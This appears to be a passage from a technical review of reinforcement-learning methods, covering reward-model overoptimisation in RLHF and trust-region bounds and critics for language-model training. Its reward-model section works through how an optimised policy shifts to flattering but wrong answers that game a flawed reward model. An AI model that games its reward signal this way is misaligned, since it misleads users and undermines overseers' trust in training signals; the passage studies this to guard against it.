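On Atari games with 30% of actions randomly repeated, DeepSPI scored higher than PPO on 41 of 61 games. It also predicted the next code better than DeepMDP. Each run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO. But the Atari runs clipped ratios at 1.1, well above the theorem's limit of 1.01, so the higher scores are not evidence for the guarantee.

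These agents also trained their policies on real experience and used the model only to improve the representation. A variant called DreamSPI trained its policy on simulated runs, which is closer to what the theorem describes. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than PPO's and DeepMDP's.

### Why a small reward error can cause a large loss

All these methods assume that the agent observes real rewards or knows the reward function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a reward model to predict people's choices between pairs of outputs, then trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. An assistant that gives three kinds of answer shows how this can fail.

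| Answer | Share of old policy's answers | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering but wrong | 1% | 0 | 2 |

The reward model's average error on the old policy's answers is 0.02, and its predictions correlate with the true rewards at 0.92. But a policy that fully maximises the predictions always flatters, and its true reward falls from 0.50 to 0. If only 0.01% of the answers in the data are flattering, the average error drops to 0.0002, but the optimised policy is the same. Therefore, no positive limit on average training error can guarantee a small loss of true reward after unrestricted optimisation.

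RLHF usually adds a penalty for KL divergence from the original policy, with a weight $\beta$. In this example, weakening the penalty helps at first and then does harm.

| $\beta$ | Flattering answers | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.00 | 0.002 |

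Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that connects the two kinds of reward. Let $G$ be the true gain over the original policy and $\hat G$ the predicted gain, each divided by the standard deviation of its reward under the original policy. If the two rewards have a correlation of $r>0$ on the original policy's visits, then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\hat G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

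Here $\chi^2$ is one less than the average ratio of new visits to old visits, where the average is taken over the new policy's visits. It penalises rare outputs much more heavily than KL divergence does. Maximising the right-hand side in the example gives 92% good answers and 8% flattering ones, for a true reward of 0.92, whereas no KL penalty achieves more than 0.78.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty in several simulations, including one where an agent gives patients insulin and the flawed reward puts too much weight on the drug's cost. The original policy had a true score of −72.6 (in thousands), and unrestricted optimisation lowered it to −599. A KL penalty on the agent's actions gave −73.4, and the $\chi^2$ penalty on its visits gave −47.6. Limiting the actions was not enough, because slightly smaller doses can gradually move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.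 Each penalty was set to the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a real designer could not observe.

### Correcting a reward model

| What the agent learns | Does the right answer depend on the policy? | What corrects a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Yes | Observed rewards |
| Environment model | No | Observed transitions |
| Reward model | No | New labels |

An agent that overrates an action can correct its estimate by trying the action and seeing a low reward. This correction fails when the reward comes from a learned model with the same error. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 2 for flattery, it will keep predicting 2 however many times the agent flatters the user. Collecting data from the next policy, as SV-API does for critics, therefore helps only if someone labels the new outputs.

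If the reward model is too simple to match people's judgments on all outputs, its best fit depends on which outputs it is trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even unlimited labels on the first policy's outputs can then leave the model inaccurate on later policies' outputs.

The mistakes can be easier to find in outputs from the new policy. In the example, about 10 of 1,000 answers from the original policy are flattering, compared with about 115 of 1,000 from the policy trained with $\beta=0.5$.

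Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated labelling over four rounds, each time collecting preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. After the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved far enough from the original. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances by the fourth round.

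Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. But using only the latest labels also prevented the collapse, even though the reward model had no more data than in the first round, so the newer outputs seem to have helped too. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Restarting the policy from its original version each round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a retrained reward model. The experiments used small language models and a simulated judge that applied the same standard to every output. If human judges also prefer flattering answers, new labels will repeat the mistake.

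## Long text sequences and language-model training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the agent has no transition probabilities to learn. Training on maths or code usually gives a single undiscounted reward at the end of the answer, such as 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 if not.

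The states a policy visits are therefore the prefixes it writes, and the prefix distribution at position $t$ gives the probability of each text before token $t$. Changing the probability of an early token changes how often every later prefix containing that token occurs. Suppose two policies differ by 0.001 in total variation at every token. Even if they share random numbers so that they agree as often as possible at each step, they write the same first 1,000 tokens only 37% of the time. Unlike a robot, which can return to a familiar position, a text never returns to an earlier prefix, because each new token makes it longer.

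### Why the policies differ without a deliberate step

The policy that writes the training answers (the behavioural policy, $\pi$) is rarely identical to the policy in training ($\pi'$), even before the first update on those answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe three causes:

- **Software.** Most systems use one program to generate answers and another to compute updates. The two add numbers in different orders and at different precision, so rounding gives slightly different probabilities from the same weights.
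- **Expert routing.** Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can flip the choice of sub-networks, and a token's probability can then differ between 0.9 and 0.001.
- **Delay.** Long answers take time to write, so many systems keep updating the model while older copies are still generating.

Developers also reuse each batch of answers for several updates, which widens the gap further.

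### What scoring whole answers removes

Many current methods have no critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as recent large models trained this way.

Scoring whole answers removes the critic's errors. An observed reward is a noisy guide to any single token, but it is correct on average for the policy that wrote the answer. (If a learned reward model supplies the score, that model's errors remain.)

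The shift in prefixes also remains. Take an answer of two tokens with reward $R$, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the importance ratios of $\pi'$ to $\pi$ for each token. Then

$$R(\rho_1\rho_2-1)=R(\rho_1-1)+R(\rho_2-1)+R(\rho_1-1)(\rho_2-1).$$

The left-hand side, averaged over the behavioural policy's answers, is the true change in return. The surrogate objective behind PPO and GRPO keeps only the first two terms on the right. The third term is the effect of changing both tokens together, since changing the first token changes how often each choice of second token arises. In the four-state task used earlier to test the surrogate, this term was −1, which turned a predicted gain of 0.5 into an actual loss of 0.5. An answer of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million pairs of tokens, each with a term like this.

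### A bound that grows with the square of the length

Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between $\pi$ and $\pi'$ at any prefix, $T$ the number of tokens, and 1 the maximum reward. The classical error bound follows from the performance difference lemma in four steps:

1. At any prefix, the behavioural policy's advantages average to zero over its own choices. The new policy's average advantage therefore comes only from the changes in probability, whose sizes add up to at most $2\alpha$. No advantage exceeds 1 in size, so the average is at most $2\alpha$ in size.
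2. Each earlier token adds at most $\alpha$ to the distance between the two prefix distributions, so at position $t$ they differ by at most $(t-1)\alpha$.
3. Using the wrong prefix distribution at position $t$ therefore causes an error of at most $2\times2\alpha\times(t-1)\alpha$.
4. Adding these errors over all positions gives

$$\big|V^{\pi'}(s_0)-L(\pi')\big|\;\le\;2T(T-1)\alpha^2\;\le\;T(T-1)\kappa,$$

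where $s_0$ is the prompt, $L(\pi')$ is the surrogate's estimate of the new return, and $\kappa$ is the largest KL divergence at any prefix. The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, $\alpha^2\le\kappa/2$.

For $T=4{,}096$ and $\kappa=0.0001$, the bound is 1,677. The true return cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is too loose to show whether the update helps.

Li, Liu and colleagues derive tighter bounds by measuring the shift in prefixes with KL divergence. KL divergences add up along a text, so the prefix distributions at position $t$ differ by at most $(t-1)\kappa$. Converting this to total variation takes a square root, so the bound on the shift grows with $\sqrt{t}$ instead of $t$. Another bound uses $K$, the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole answers. In their example $K=0.01$, or an average of about 0.0000024 per token, so the two policies' token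 distributions barely differ at most positions.

| How the bound measures the shift | Error bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change at each token (classical) | $T(T-1)\kappa$ | 1,677 |
| KL divergence added up along the prefix | $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\kappa$ | 35.0 |
| KL divergence of whole answers | $2T\sqrt{\kappa K}$ | 8.2 |
| Total variation of whole answers, $D$ | $4T\alpha D$ | 4.1 |

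The last row assumes that direct measurement gives $\alpha=0.005$ and $D=0.05$. The paper calls its guarantees non-vacuous, but 8.2 and 4.1 still exceed the maximum reward.

The second bound makes no assumption about $K$ and falls below 1 when the divergence $\kappa$ is below about 0.0000029. With $K$ fixed at 0.01, the third bound falls below 1 when $\kappa$ is below about 0.0000015. But $K$ cannot be 0.01 when $\kappa$ is that small, because $K$ is at most $T\kappa$, or about 0.006.

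Even then, the bound certifies only an update with a predicted gain close to 1, which would take a model from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. Certifying a gain of one percentage point would require $\kappa$ to be below 0.00000003. The paper's main experiment used a threshold of 0.05, more than a million times larger.

### Discarding whole answers

Trust Region Masking computes the KL divergence at every token of each sampled answer and drops the whole answer from the update if any token's divergence exceeds a threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that neither PPO's clipping nor the masking of single tokens can replace this. PPO does not clip a large ratio when the advantage is negative, so a ratio inflated by rounding or a flipped expert choice can cause a huge, mistaken gradient. Masking single tokens removes such gradients but leaves the two policies as far apart as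 before.

Dropping whole answers does not bring the policies closer either. The check also covers only the prefixes in the batch, whereas the bounds require a maximum over every prefix the model could write. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a certain prefix, and the policies differ by a KL divergence of 1 there and agree everywhere else. A batch of 512 answers misses the prefix 95% of the time, and the check then detects no problem. The paper proves with a similar example that no limit on $K$ can control $\kappa$.

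The paper concedes that masking cannot provide the missing guarantee. The bound applies only if every reachable prefix is within the threshold, and then there is nothing to mask. The paper suggests keeping the share of accepted answers above 70% as a check, but when the software computes the divergence exactly, a single rejected answer shows that the condition has failed.

They also prove a guarantee that doesn't need the condition. It says the gain is at least the predicted gain minus the rejection rate, the total variation distance between whole answers, and a bound on the error within the accepted answers. If the method rejects 5% of answers and the distance is 0.05, the first two terms add up to 0.10. The version of the error bound that needs no global condition grows exponentially with length.

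Masking also discards long answers more often than short ones. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, masking keeps 95% of 500-token answers but only 66% of 4,096-token answers. Hard problems often need long reasoning, so the paper proposes variants that adjust for length.

In the paper's own experiments on competition maths with an 8-billion-parameter model, masking worked well as a practical filter, keeping training stable where PPO's clipping did not. Two looser thresholds, one on the largest divergence and one on the average, failed when used separately but worked when combined.

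### Using the average divergence

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same quadratic bound and another one that avoids the maximum. Let $\bar D$ be the total variation distance summed over the tokens of an answer and averaged over the behavioural policy's answers. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size,

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)\;\ge\;L(\pi')-4R_{\max}\bar D.$$

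The proof compares the importance ratio of each token with that of the text after it. The average distance of a token's ratio from 1 is twice the total variation at that token, and these averages add up to $2\bar D$ over the answer. The average distance from 1 for the combined ratio of all later tokens is at most 2, however long the text.

An agent can estimate $\bar D$ from its samples, but this bound can never guarantee an improvement. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most $2R_{\max}\bar D$, so after subtracting $4R_{\max}\bar D$, the lower bound on the change is at most $-2R_{\max}\bar D$. A simpler argument already shows that the loss can't exceed $2R_{\max}\bar D$, because the two policies can be paired so that they write different answers with probability at most $\bar D$, and a different answer lowers the reward by at most $2R_{\max}$.

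The evidence for their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), therefore comes from experiments. DPPO replaces PPO's limit on importance ratios with a limit on the estimated divergence at each token. The simplest estimate is the change in the probability of the token the model wrote.

| Token's probability | Importance ratio | PPO, range 0.8–1.2 | Probability moved | DPPO, limit 0.15 |
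|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Outside | 0.0099 | Inside |
| From 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Inside | 0.19 | Outside |

Like PPO's clipping, DPPO only stops a token's own term from pushing the policy further away.

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable method should therefore approach 100% accuracy on them, and DPPO came close. Methods with no trust region collapsed as the gap grew between the probabilities computed by the generating and training software, even though learning rates in this field are often as low as one millionth.

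The choice of policy from which the trust region is measured also mattered. Some systems recompute the old probabilities with the training software and limit the change from those. When the team changed DPPO to do this, its performance collapsed. The limit has to apply to the distance from the policy that generated the answers, as the theory requires.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent a collapse. They prevented it by blocking only the updates on failed answers where a token's probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A limit of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. They suggest that punishing a token the model considers likely damages what it already knows, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

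In five larger set-ups, DPPO learned faster and more steadily than GRPO and CISPO, another critic-free method. In a mixture-of-experts model, it also beat versions of those methods that record which experts the model used during generation and reuse them in training.

### Taking account of position

A change to one token affects every token that follows, so earlier changes affect more of the answer. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a token's contribution to the error bound is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. The paper's method, CPPO, therefore sets stricter limits on early tokens. It also keeps a running total of divergence over the prefix and tightens the limit on the next token if that total is too high.

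They compared several methods on the AIME maths competitions of 2024 to 2026. The scores are percentages of correct answers at each method's best checkpoint.

| Method | 1.7B parameters | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, largest divergence | 25.2 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average divergence | 26.9 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
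| CPPO | 31.9 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Masking by the largest divergence, the version closest to the theory, did worst on the largest model. That run also allowed the longest answers, about 16,000 tokens, so the penalty on length may have contributed. Randomly reassigning CPPO's limits to different positions lowered its score, which suggests it matters that the limits are strict early in the answer, not just that they vary.

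CPPO's improvement bound is no more informative than the others. At the settings for the 1.7B model, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens and rewards of at most 1, the error term is about 377,000.

*EPIC* starts from an exact formula instead of a bound. For each token, it multiplies the behavioural policy's advantage by the importance ratio of the whole prefix up to and including that token. Summing these products over each answer, then averaging over answers sampled from the behavioural policy, gives the true change in return, with no error from the shift in prefixes. But the formula needs exact advantages, and the prefix ratio becomes unstable in long texts. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the prefix ratio after 4,096 tokens is about 60.

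The practical version of EPIC therefore takes the $t$-th root of the ratio after $t$ tokens, which turns 60 back into 1.001, and uses GRPO's whole-answer advantages. Both changes depart from the exact formula. Li, Wu and colleagues nevertheless report an average score of 39.3% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 28.7% for GRPO and 32.8% for GSPO, which clips whole answers. These scores are averages over three runs, each with eight updates per batch, which makes the shift larger than usual. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) also aims to correct the shift in long tasks, starting from the off-policy policy gradient.

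### Reusing answers or writing new ones

Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, tested how much a model can learn from one batch before the shift does harm. They trained two models repeatedly on fixed answers to 1,000 prompts. The models usually needed dozens of updates to get the most from the batch, far more than the typical four or so. Beyond that, the policy kept drifting while its performance levelled off or fell. They then used the drifted model as a teacher for the original one, with a limit on how far the original could move. The retrained model performed as well or better with a much smaller KL divergence, so much of the drift had been unnecessary.

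Fresh answers help most when several models share a conversation and train in turn, because each update changes the text that the other models read. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *TeamTR* that the penalty in the improvement bound grows with the square of the number of models if they all train on conversations recorded at the start of the round, but only in proportion to the number if the team holds new conversations after each update. For five models with equal update limits, the penalties are 15 and 5 times that of a single update, respectively. Holding new conversations resembles next-policy sampling, since each model trains on conversations that its updated partners produce, but it takes extra computation.

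### How accurate critics are on long answers

A critic could assign credit to each token separately, which a score for the whole answer cannot do. But *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that accurate critics are difficult and expensive to train for large language models, and that this has led practitioners towards methods without a critic. It proposes a critic that generates written reasoning before it estimates a value.

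With rewards of 0 and 1, the true value of a prefix is the probability that the policy will complete it correctly. Researchers can estimate this probability by having the policy complete the prefix many times. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at several points in each answer and checked whether the critic's estimates moved in the right direction between points. PPO's critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, the model made a false claim that cut its chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose by almost 4.

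Their own critic computes each value by adding a contribution from every token. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, or 53.9% counting only changes that stood out from the measurement noise. Yet training with it raised average maths scores over PPO by 7.0 points on one model and 8.4 on another. The small gain in directional accuracy probably doesn't explain all of that improvement.

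Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics can distinguish successful answers from failed ones but miss sharp changes within an answer. They trace part of the problem to the training target, which is the final reward $R$ at every token. If $v_t$ is the critic's value at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is its average over the answer, then

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

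The last term penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data this would be harmless, because the best fit at each prefix would still be its true value. But most long prefixes appear only once in the training data, so the critic is trained on only one outcome for each. Neighbouring prefixes are also almost identical, and training on all of them pushes their values in the same direction.

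As a remedy, the team trains the critic on only three well-separated tokens per answer. This reduced the error in how values vary within an answer by 36% at a point 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. In both studies, the reference values came from the policy the critic was evaluating, so these errors appear even before an update changes which prefixes the policy produces.

PPO can still learn with such a critic because these experiments compute a token's advantage as the final reward minus the critic's value for the prefix before that token. That value is the same whichever token comes next, so before clipping, the critic's errors add noise to the update without changing its average direction. A method that chose tokens by comparing their estimated values, such as a greedy update, would not have this protection.
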